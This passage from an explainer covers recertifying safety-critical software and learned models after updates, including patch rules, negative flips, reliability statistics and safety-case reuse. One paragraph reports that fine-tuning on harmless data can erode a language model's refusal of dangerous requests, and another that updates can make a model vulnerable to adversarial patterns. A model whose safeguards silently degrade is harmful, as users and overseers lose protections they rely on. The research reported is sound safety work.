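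Certified products can still contain such faults. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, point to critical weaknesses in products that held Common Criteria certificates at high assurance levels, including flaws that let attackers recover secret keys. It is also hard to tell which certified products a newly discovered weakness affects, because the information is scattered across many documents and the relationships between products are unclear. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software to search tens of thousands of these documents automatically.

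### Patched or certified

When someone discovers a weakness in a certified product, its maker writes a patch. Under the CCDB rules for Common Criteria, the patched product is a changed product, and no certificate covers it until the change has gone through the scheme's procedures. Until then, customers must either keep the certified version with its known weakness or run the patched version without a certificate.

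Assurance continuity is meant to shorten that period. The developer writes an impact analysis report that describes each change, identifies the evidence it affects and argues how much it matters. If the authority agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing. If the effect is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply. *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024), from India's IC3S scheme, presents the lighter route as a way to avoid "detailed and costly re-evaluation". This route works only if the authority trusts the developer, who has an interest in calling a change minor.

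When attackers are already using a hole, installing the patch will usually be the better choice, because the danger is known and the lost assurance is only a possibility. The choice is harder for the safety computer, because a bad patch to the braking program could injure someone the same day, even if nobody attacks the system.

Two papers from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, discuss how this affects innovation. *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* ("Certification of AI Systems"; Heesen, spring 2020) describes certificates as snapshots of systems that keep changing. Regular updates can turn even conventional software into something like a new product.

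The white paper that followed in November, *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, includes Müller-Quade's complaint that costly recertification holds back improvements. The paper gives no figures or cases to support this, so it is an informed opinion. But firms do have an incentive to leave a product alone, because improving it means paying for recertification straight away, while leaving it unchanged costs nothing until something goes wrong.

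Heesen and colleagues suggest recertifying continuously learning systems at regular intervals, as inspectors do with cars, and lengthening the intervals if no irregularities appear. Assessors could compare the current version with a frozen copy of the old one. When a manufacturer replaces one module, such as a car's pedestrian recognition, assessors might recertify only that module, provided they also consider how it works with the others. Finally, they suggest certifying the development process, because that certificate would not expire when the product changes. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that a good process supports only modest claims about any one product.

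### How European rules treat patches now

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the EUCC, the European Union's own certification scheme based on Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amends it and defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate. Its examples include fixes for exploitable vulnerabilities, so many security patches need a new evaluation. Several minor changes can add up to a major one, and a bug fix in one part of a product may count as major because its effects are hard to predict. For a minor change, the certification body now writes a maintenance report and issues no new certificate.

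The scheme also offers a faster route, in which a manufacturer has its procedure for making and installing patches assessed along with the product. *Patch Management in ISO/IEC15408 & ISO/IEC18045* (2019), from the Spanish laboratory jtsec, proposed a similar idea. Once the procedure has been assessed, the manufacturer may release certain patches immediately, but has five working days to take the steps below, which come from the scheme's text as reproduced by Lexaris.

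| What the patch does | What the manufacturer does within five working days | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Changes functions outside the evaluated part | Reports it to the certification body | The certificate stays as it is |
| Makes a minor change agreed in advance | Sends it to the laboratory for review | The certification body decides on an updated certificate |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Sends it to the laboratory for re-evaluation | Customers can use the patch while the laboratory works |

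The EUCC allows customers to run a version that fixes a critical security hole before its evaluation is finished, which is better than leaving them exposed. A major change that fixes a less serious hole has to go through the ordinary review first, so customers may wait longer for it.

The fast route depends on knowing what a patch can affect. During the original certification, the laboratory checks that the product's parts are separate enough that changes outside the evaluated part don't weaken its security. Developers of hand-written software can support such a claim by comparing the old and new code line by line and tracing which other parts use the changed lines.

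## What happens to safety when a learned model is updated?

Suppose the makers of the warehouse detector retrain it on new images and release version 1.1. An assessor who compares the two versions line by line may find that the program code hasn't changed, because retraining changes the model's parameters instead. There may be millions of these, and nearly all of them have probably shifted a little.

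### Why developers can't trace the effects

Impact analysis worked for the forgotten braking speed because a person had written each braking rule to meet a requirement. In a learned model, training produces the rules. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) argue in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, that the specification must therefore cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. They also argue that most earlier standards do not fit machine learning systems.

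The detector's score for one image depends on many parameters, and each parameter affects the scores of many images, so no single parameter corresponds to the requirement to stop for a kneeling worker. If the developers add a thousand pictures of people in yellow rain jackets to the training data, training adjusts some of the same parameters that the detector uses for people who kneel. Detection of kneeling workers may get better or worse. The developers can't tell which from the list of new pictures, so they have to test the updated detector.

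No one can test a model on every possible image. The National Academies explain that safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, where an image between two training examples gets an answer between theirs. Temperature tests on relays rely on similar continuity, but temperature is a single number, and it is much less clear which photographs lie "between" one of a standing man and one of a crouching man.

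### Five kinds of change

Retraining is only one way in which a model's behaviour can change after certification.

| Change | Example in the warehouse | Why people may overlook the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The makers add images and release version 1.1 | The average result improves |
| Learning in use | The detector adjusts its parameters every night | Nobody issues a new version number |
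| Compression or new hardware | The makers round the parameters so that the model fits a cheaper chip | It is supposedly the same model |
| Altered input processing | A replacement camera sharpens its pictures | The parameters are identical |
| A supplier replaces a general-purpose model | An outside company's language model, which reads the supervisors' notes on closed aisles, gets a successor | The warehouse has changed nothing |

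Some of these changes are unintended. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes that people make through updates, changes that designers build in by letting a system learn, and accidental changes, for example when someone alters the hardware. A technician who replaces a broken camera with a newer one may not realise that this affects the detector.

Compressing a model may change its behavior, so an assessor should treat a compressed detector as a new configuration until somebody has tested it. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested language models with rounded parameters and left open whether the rounding format affects the answers to individual questions.

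### Version 1.1 misses fewer people

The makers run both versions on the same ten million encounters with people. Version 1.0 misses 200 people and version 1.1 misses 140, which is 30 per cent fewer. Version 1.1 detects 120 of the people version 1.0 missed and still misses the other 80, but it also misses 60 people whom version 1.0 detected. These 60 are negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong.

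The makers then count the encounters with kneeling workers separately.

| People in the robot's way | Encounters | Missed by version 1.0 | Missed by version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling workers | 100,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 9,900,000 | 190 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 200 | 140 |

After the update, a kneeling worker's chance of being missed rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, while everyone else's falls from about 1 in 52,000 to 1 in 110,000. The old model also missed at most 10 of the 50 kneeling workers the new model misses, so at least 40 of the 60 negative flips (people the old model detected but the new one misses) involve someone kneeling.

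This can happen even if the developers make no mistakes. The National Academies point out that training tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Kneeling workers make up only one encounter in a hundred, so a moderate gain in accuracy on everyone else can hide a large loss on them.

The certificate, however, is a claim that the robot stops for anyone in its way, including kneeling workers. If the safety case for version 1.0 relied on missing no more than 1 in 10,000 kneeling workers, that step of the argument is false for version 1.1, no matter how good the average is. Kneeling workers may also be in more danger than others when the robot fails to stop, because they can't step aside quickly.

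The same update can make one customer's warehouse safer and another's more dangerous, because its effect depends on how many of the people encountered are kneeling. Version 1.1 would miss fewer people in total than version 1.0 only if kneeling workers made up less than about 2.5 per cent of encounters. In a warehouse with many low shelves, where the share was 5 per cent, version 1.0 would miss about 232 people in ten million encounters and version 1.1 about 336.

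A smaller test would probably not have revealed the problem. In a test of 100,000 encounters, about 1,000 would involve kneeling workers. Version 1.0 would miss an average of 0.1 kneeling workers per test and version 1.1 an average of 0.5, so the makers would quite likely see neither version miss one.

### Negative flips in image classifiers

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon (2020) measured how often replacing an image classifier turns right answers into wrong ones. They tested classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In one comparison, they used two copies of the same design, ResNet-152, that differed only in the random values their parameters had before training. Both copies classified 78.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If half of those differences go each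 way, replacing one copy with the other changes the answer from right to wrong on 5.2 per cent of all test images without changing the average accuracy.

They also tried the changes that developers usually make on purpose. The error rates below are percentages of the test images.

| Change | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design (ResNet-18), trained again | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 |
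| Larger design (ResNet-50) | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 |
| Twice as many training images per category | 28.58 | 23.65 | 3.98 |
| 1,000 categories instead of 500, tested on the original 500 | 19.30 | 23.65 | 8.05 |

If the errors of the two ResNet-18 models had been unrelated, about 21 per cent of the images would have flipped from right to wrong. In fact 6.44 per cent did, so the models share many of their errors, but far from all. Even when Yan and colleagues started from the same pre-trained parameters and adapted them twice to photographs of plants and animals, 7.77 per cent of the test images flipped.

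Flips were still common when Ricci, Biondi and colleagues added categories to a ResNet-18 in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). On ImageNet, they found 9.15 per cent negative flips without countermeasures and about 6 per cent with their own training method. They attribute this to more categories sharing the same space, which shrinks the correct category's lead over its nearest rival. If the detector's makers trained it to recognise pallet trucks as well, it might start to mistake some people for pallet trucks.

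These classifiers get about a quarter of their test images wrong, so their flip rates are weak evidence about a detector that misses one person in 50,000. But the rates show that an updated model can improve on average and still fail on many cases the old model got right, and that the size of the average gain is a poor predictor of the number of these new failures.

### When a supplier replaces a language model

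Language models change often, and many companies use them through an interface to a supplier's computers. When the supplier offers a successor under a new name, the customer can switch to it by changing one line of settings. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested what happens when a customer switches models but keeps the same prompt, or written instructions. They had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors.

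With one prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent on one collection of queries, and from 60.3 to 38.7 per cent on another. Yu and colleagues reported a negative flip rate of 28.0 per cent. With another prompt, which had the model work through a list of questions about each passage, the same replacement slightly improved agreement on both collections. A supplier could therefore truthfully call a new model better even if it made one customer's product much worse.

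Smaller updates caused less trouble. The rate with the first prompt was 2.3 per cent between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google released the four versions from 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months in 2026, so a customer who wanted to check each one would have had to test about once a month. Grading search results is not a safety task, but a warehouse that used such a model to read notes about closed aisles would have the same reason to repeat its tests after every replacement.

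Testers could save effort if they knew in advance which cases were likely to go from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a warning sign in five updates of openly available language models. Each update raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old versions had solved. On a general-knowledge question about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

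Sheng and Lu found that negative flips in multiple-choice questions tended to occur where the old model was least confident. This pattern was weaker in mathematics and weakest in programming. Other signals, such as how much the two versions' probabilities differed, predicted negative flips for some tasks and updates but not for others. No signal they tried could reliably replace the list of affected parts that developers of ordinary software get from impact analysis.

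Some apparent flips are only chance, because language models often choose their words partly at random. Cacioli therefore put each of 2,000 exam questions to each model ten times and counted only changes too large to be noise. Average accuracy rose from 44.9 per cent with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7 per cent with Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. A check that randomly swapped the version labels confirmed that there were more gains than chance would produce but did not confirm the same for losses, so the number of losses is less certain. Qwen 3 got worse at law, and in a separate comparison Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, although both models improved overall.

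### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even if version 1.1 had scored the same as version 1.0 for every group in the test, including kneeling workers, the two might still behave differently outside it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test data but behave differently in other conditions. The developers can't distinguish these models by their test scores, so which one they get is a matter of chance.

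To demonstrate this, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same images with the same program. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices during training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not clearly predict its score on the pixelated images.

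The same thing happened with a medical model that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave similarly trustworthy probabilities for the familiar cameras, but for the new camera one copy's were less trustworthy than the other's. A clinic that bought a new camera therefore couldn't tell from the original test results how well its copy would work with it.

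Underspecification is a different problem from training on unsuitable data. If the data were wrong for the new camera, all ten copies should have got worse in much the same way. Underspecification also means that a certifier can't rely on the training recipe alone. Even if the detector's makers retrained it with the same images and program, the new model would behave differently in dim aisles or with a smeared lens, and only tests in those conditions would reveal it.

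### Side effects of fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a general-purpose model by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on examples of one task. Even harmless examples, such as a company's stock records, can weaken the model's safety behaviour, like refusing dangerous requests. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning quickly eroded such safeguards, even when users meant no harm. It compares this with catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task loses its ability to do an old one.

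A company that fine-tunes a model on stock records will naturally test whether the model handles them better. The company may not think to test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, because nobody intended to change that.

An update can also make a model easier to attack without making it less accurate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases where the old model withstood an attack and the new one does not. For example, an updated detector might start to miss workers when someone sticks a misleading pattern on their jackets. Tests that use only ordinary pictures would not reveal this, because the detector would still recognise the workers in them.

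### What this means for assessors

In a study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts about how changes in AI systems affect assessment. Fourteen had technical jobs in industry, eight were researchers and four were assessors. They described difficulties at every stage, from testing a system to deciding how long a certificate should last.

Assessors struggle to separate wanted changes from unwanted ones because they can't foresee which new data will alter a model's behaviour. They often have to reassess the whole system after each round of learning. Tools for continuous checking exist, but the interviewees considered them expensive and immature, and said the tools find a deviation only after it has happened. Some organisations avoid retraining altogether because they fear unwanted changes. When organisations do retrain a model for use in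 another region, the extension often fails and they have to go back to the old version.

Brecker and colleagues conclude that assessors should decide how long each AI system's certificate is valid based on how quickly the system's data and surroundings change, rather than give every system the same fixed period, such as three years. They also recommend that assessors keep monitoring both. Under this approach, the warehouse's certificate for version 1.0 might need an early review if the firm installed low shelves, even if the detector had not changed.

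The interviews took place between August and November 2022, so the comments on tools may be out of date. Only four of the interviewees were assessors, so the study is better evidence of which problems practitioners meet than of how often they meet them. But the experiments on negative flips support the study's central point by showing that even a successful update can change individual results in ways the developers did not foresee.

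### The cost of keeping the old version

Refusing every update would keep the certificate for version 1.0 valid, but the robots would miss 120 people whom version 1.1 would have detected. If the robots meet ten million people a year, delaying the update by three months would cause about 15 more misses overall, with about 10 fewer among kneeling workers and about 25 more among everyone else.

An unchanged model can also get worse as its surroundings change. Brecker and colleagues give the example of the grocery delivery service Instacart, which used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed what people bought. Brecker and colleagues argue that regulators who allow locked models but exclude continuously learning ones may overlook this danger. That is a fair criticism of treating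 a locked model as safe indefinitely, but it doesn't show that continuous learning is safer. A model that adapts to new shopping habits can also pick up new errors, and there may be too little time between rounds of learning for anyone to find them.

The National Academies treat regular improvement as a requirement for systems in open surroundings, where new kinds of objects keep appearing. Developers have to notice the new objects, collect data about them and retrain the model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also regard regular updates as necessary for safety, but add that a complete new evaluation is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or requires data that the developers can't obtain.

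The detector's makers could have the robot stop whenever either version detects a person. It would then miss only the 80 people whom both versions miss, but it would need more computing power and would probably stop unnecessarily more often. The makers could also train a version 1.2 with many more pictures of kneeling workers. That version would probably detect them better, but it would have negative flips of its own, perhaps among people carrying boxes, and the makers would have to look for them.

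## How much of the old evidence still counts after an update?

A new version of the detector has no record of its own. Repeating every test behind version 1.0's certificate might make each update cost as much as the original approval, but if the makers relied on the old results, they could miss the new version's failures with kneeling workers. An assessor therefore needs to know how much evidence a new version requires and how much of it can come from the old one.

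### What a fresh start costs

Suppose a fleet of robots runs for n hours without a dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is p per hour, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−pn). The assessor wants the record to be long enough that a system with rate p would have at most a small probability, α, of producing it by luck. Setting e^(−pn) equal to α gives:

*n = ln(1/α) / p*

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the fleet needs about 3/p hours.

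Suppose the robot's whole stopping system must have no more than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper end of SIL 3. The detector could not meet this limit alone, because version 1.0 misses 1 person in 50,000, but the system includes a backup that catches nearly all of those misses. To show that the system meets the limit, the fleet needs about 30 million failure-free hours, which would take 1,000 robots 3.4 years of running day and night. This is three times as long as Littlewood and Strigini's formula requires, but that formula gives only an even chance of further failure-free running.

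If the makers update the software every month, each version gathers about 730,000 robot-hours. Even with no failures, that supports a limit of only about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 40 times weaker than 10⁻⁷ and in the SIL 1 band. To support 10⁻⁷ within a month, the makers would need about 41,000 robots.

The system must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour has only a 5 per cent chance of running for 30 million hours without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its rate must be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 28 times lower. If the fleet has one failure during that time, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

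Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. American traffic accidents killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A larger fleet could finish sooner, but its software would probably still change along the way.

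Adding up the hours of successive versions can understate the failure rate of the current one. Twelve monthly versions that run for a total of 8.76 million hours without a failure would support a limit of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour if all twelve had the same failure rate. But if the December version is worse than the others, with a rate of 10⁻⁶, it still has a 48 per cent chance of getting through its month without a failure, and the pooled limit would then be three times too low for the software in use.

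Analysts can separate the evidence by software version only if the logs record the version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes logs that record the software version and driving conditions for every decision. An analyst then counts only the decisions made under particular conditions by one version, such as version 5.2 at city junctions with traffic lights, on dry days, at 10 to 15 metres per second. The evidence that remains is more relevant, but there is less of it, which worsens the shortage of hours.

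The log also has to record whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad show that without this distinction, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. In the warehouse, a false alarm delays work by a few seconds, while a miss can injure someone. Misses are also harder to count because the detector can't log a person it failed to see, so somebody has to find them afterwards, for example by reviewing video.

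Tests aimed at a known weakness need far fewer encounters. If the safety case allows the detector to miss 1 kneeling worker in 10,000, the formula requires 30,000 encounters with kneeling workers and no misses. Neither version is likely to pass, since version 1.0 would miss about 3 and version 1.1 about 15. If the makers instead allowed up to seven misses, version 1.0 would fail about 1 per cent of the time and version 1.1 would pass about 2 per cent of the time.

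This test would distinguish the two versions, although passing it would not prove that a version meets the limit. In ordinary use, the robots would need about three million encounters to meet 30,000 kneeling workers, which would take nearly four months if they meet ten million people a year. The makers could save time by asking people to kneel in front of the camera, but only if they already suspected that kneeling was a problem.

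### Giving credit for an improved system

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 have the same purpose and share most of their training images, so treating every version as completely new wastes information. Bayesian statistics offers a way to use this information. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it as test results come in. But few assessors could honestly say how likely each rate is.

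In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, explain how this works for a system's probability of failing on a random demand. Suppose the assessor is 1 − α sure that this probability is at most y. The most pessimistic prior puts all of that confidence exactly at y and all of the doubt at one worse value, z. After n tests without failure, the expected probability of failure is at most:

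*[y(1−y)ⁿ(1−α) + z(1−z)ⁿα] / [(1−y)ⁿ(1−α) + (1−z)ⁿα]*

Here z is the value that gives the worst result. The worst case is a moderately bad system that passed the tests by luck, because a system that nearly always fails would not have passed, and one only slightly worse than y would do little harm.

For example, if y is 1 in 10,000 and confidence is 90 per cent, the expected probability of failure before any tests could be as high as 0.1, because the remaining 10 per cent of doubt allows for a system that always fails. After 1,000 tests without failure, the expected probability is at most 0.00014.

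The formula assumes that the tests are independent and represent ordinary use. A robot that passes the same three packers all night provides less evidence of safety than one that keeps meeting new people. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative methods to cases where the tests may not be independent.

To give a new system credit for the old one's record, the assessor needs a belief about each. Suppose the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that the new system is no worse than the old. Even if the two doubts don't overlap, they total 11 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 89 per cent confident that the new system also fails at most once in 1,000 demands. With y = 0.001 and α = 0.11, the formula gives the second column of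 this table. The last column adds a belief that the old system might have no faults.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure it is no worse | 90% sure it is no worse, and 50% sure the old system is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000037 |

The old evidence helps a lot at first. After ten tests of the new system, the expected probability of failure is about 0.005, while an observer with no prior opinion would need about 190 tests to reach that figure. By 1,000 tests the advantage is gone, and further tests hardly improve the result. The new system may be only as good as the old one, which may fail once in 1,000 demands, and no number of successful tests contradicts either possibility.

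Littlewood and colleagues call this limit a floor. An assessor can get below it by assigning some probability to the old system being perfect, which may be reasonable for a simple program. Doing so would make no sense for version 1.0 of the detector, which is known to have missed 200 people.

The assessor can also lower the floor by giving a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate. Using that distribution as the prior for the new system is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Failure-free tests soon rule out a very bad system, but if the old system was very bad, the new one may still be moderately bad and pass many tests by luck. In one example, the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average. After 100,000 failure-free tests of the new system, the conservative estimate of its failure rate is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, while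 using the old system's distribution as the prior would give 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, about a third of that.

Using the old record does not always reduce the amount of testing, either. In another example, with 90 per cent confidence in the improvement, the conservative method needs 100,000 tests to reach an expected failure probability of 1.14 × 10⁻⁴. With the ordinary formula, about 40,000 tests are enough to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is no higher than that.

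The hardest number to justify is the confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues did not know of any case where practitioners had estimated it. For a bug fix, they suggested 50 per cent as a cautious value, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it. Adding a separate safety check to an otherwise unchanged system could justify much more confidence, though the check might introduce a design fault.

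The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a self-driving car that has driven through a winter and now faces a summer. Difficult situations fall from 14 per cent of the total in winter to 9 per cent in summer, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 failure-free summer situations, the method gives 84.4 per cent confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer situations. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises that confidence to 89.9 per cent.

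The winter record therefore replaces about 120 summer situations, so each winter situation is worth about an eighth of a summer one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Reuse in new surroundings can also go badly wrong. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which engineers reused on Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would not place greater demands on it.

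Version 1.1 is better than version 1.0 at detecting people in general but worse at detecting kneeling workers. The update gained 120 detections and lost 60, a difference far too large to be chance, so an assessor could be almost certain that the average had improved. Suppose the assessor then assumes, with 90 per cent confidence, that version 1.1 is also no worse with kneeling workers, and is 99 per cent sure that version 1.0's miss rate for them is at most 0.0001. Version 1.1's true miss rate for kneeling workers is 0.0005, so it has a 61 per cent chance of detecting 1,000 of them in a row. If it does, the method gives an expected miss rate of at most 0.00014, less than a third of the true rate.

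The method is conservative only about what the assessor has not specified, so it can't correct a mistaken belief that the assessor supplies. The makers should therefore justify the belief that the update is an improvement separately for each group of people the safety case mentions.

### Proving that an update is harmless

Testers can only sample a model's behaviour, while a proof can cover every case in a stated range. Engineers might use a verification program to try to prove that a detector still finds the worker in a photograph when every pixel becomes up to 2 per cent brighter or darker. If the range is too large to handle, the program splits it into smaller cases and proves each separately. Finding useful splits takes much of the computing time.

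Incremental verification reuses that work after an update. The program starts from the old splits, checks whether the proof of each case still holds with the new parameters, and searches for new splits only where it doesn't. This saves the most time when the parameters change little. But the proofs still cover only small variations of particular photographs, so even a very long list of them would not cover every possible image of a kneeling worker.

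Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead calculate in advance which updates would be harmless. They look for a region of parameter values, T, around the current model's parameters, such that every model in the region keeps a chosen property:

*For every set of parameters θ′ in T, the average of φ(θ′) is at most δ*

Here φ measures error on the old task and δ is the most error allowed. Any later update that stays inside T keeps the property, whatever new data or training method the developers use.

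For example, a detector might have two parameters. It multiplies each of two image features by its own parameter, adds the results to get a score, and reports a person if the score is at least 4. In one picture of a worker, the features are 3 and 1. With parameters of 2 and −1, the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so the detector reports a person.

If each parameter can move by up to 0.2 in either direction, the lowest possible score is 1.8 × 3 − 1.2 × 1 = 4.2, so every detector in this range still finds the worker. If the parameters could move by 0.3, the score might fall to 3.8 and the guarantee would fail. The largest safe movement is 0.25, which gives a box with the first parameter between 1.75 and 2.25 and the second between −1.25 and −0.75.

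Suppose retraining on new images then produces parameters of 2.6 and −1.1. The first is outside its range, so the developers move it to the nearest allowed value, 2.25, a step called projection. They leave the second alone. The new detector scores the old picture at 2.25 × 3 − 1.1 × 1 = 5.65 and still finds the worker, but it loses part of what it learned from the new images.

For a real network, a program carries the lowest and highest possible values through every layer, which takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally. The program searches for the largest box of parameter values that keeps the worst-case error within the limit, then computes the accuracy that box guarantees. If the developers update the model several times, they stay within the overlap of all the boxes, so their room for change shrinks.

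The guarantee can reduce accuracy on new tasks and slow training. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a small network learned one pair of digits, then reached only 20 per cent accuracy on a second pair when it had to learn them without leaving its box. Freezing the 5 per cent of parameters that mattered most to the old task raised this to 39 per cent. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a sample of the new digits to choose which parameters to leave free, accuracy rose to 73 per cent, though results varied widely between runs. In a separate timing test on two digit tasks, their method took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

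The tests on larger models changed only their final layers. To classify hateful comments, the researchers kept existing language models fixed and trained one layer on top of each. They then adapted that layer to five other collections of comments. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original collection, but sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new one.

The calculated ranges grow wider than the true ones as they pass through a deep network, which is a reason to concentrate on the last layers. To keep the guarantee, the program may have to leave the early layers almost unchanged. But an update that teaches the detector to recognise a new kind of shape may need to change those early layers.

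In these experiments, the property was average accuracy on the old task, which can hide losses on rare cases. A box that allowed at most 200 misses in ten million encounters would not rule out version 1.1, which misses 140. The makers could add a separate limit for kneeling workers, but they would again have to know that kneeling mattered.

The proof also covers only a finite set of test data, so extending it to future encounters again requires a statistical argument. With N test cases, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues leave a margin of √(ln(1/β) / 2N) between the measured error and the limit, where β is the accepted risk of being wrong. For 100,000 encounters with kneeling workers and a β of 5 per cent, the margin is 0.39 percentage points, or 39 times the permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Shrinking the margin to that rate would take about 150 million encounters. A formula designed for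 rare failures would require far fewer, but still about 30,000 even if the detector missed nobody.

The method comes too late for version 1.1. The makers of that version let nearly all the parameters change, so it probably lies outside any box that a program could certify around version 1.0. They could train a different update that stayed inside a box with a limit for kneeling workers. That update would keep the old performance on the test images of people kneeling, but it might gain fewer than 120 new detections.

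### Tracing a change through the safety case

Besides test results, a safety case contains requirements, checks on the training data and assumptions about the robot, and an update may leave many of these unchanged. An assessor who knows which claim each piece of evidence supports can look for the claims that the update affects.

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, for building such a safety case. Developers work through six stages:

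1. Define the learned component's task, its surroundings and its safety requirements.
2. Translate these into requirements that developers can measure on a model.
3. Justify the choice of data.
4. Justify the way the model learns.
5. Verify the model on data it has not seen.
6. Check that it remains safe as part of the whole system.

Each stage has a template to fill in, which connects claims to evidence and lists the context and assumptions. Later results can require a return to an earlier stage.

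*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. The safety requirements state that the detector must find a sign correctly in 95 per cent of video frames taken within 80 metres of it, keep false detections to less than 1 per cent per frame, and locate the sign to within 1.2 metres. The developers turn these requirements into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects, false detections and errors of position. The model must reach that score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

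This list determines which failures an update can reveal. An overall score for the warehouse detector would hide how often it misses kneeling workers, just as the average miss rate does. If the makers had listed standing, crouching and kneeling as separate conditions, alongside lighting, version 1.1 would have had to meet the requirement for each posture. AMLAS provides a place to record such conditions but relies on experts in the field to think of them.

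*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes reusing parts of such a safety case after an update. During the original development, engineers set up monitors for the argument's assumptions. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess which parts of the safety case the change affects. They record their reasons and decide whether to retrain the model, restrict its use or only revise the argument. After retraining, they repeat only the AMLAS activities that the change affects.

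For version 1.1, an assessor might sort the evidence like this:

| AMLAS stage | Evidence for version 1.0 | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Description of the robot, the aisles and the need to stop | Still valid if none of these have changed |
| Requirements | Permitted miss rates for each group of people | Still valid |
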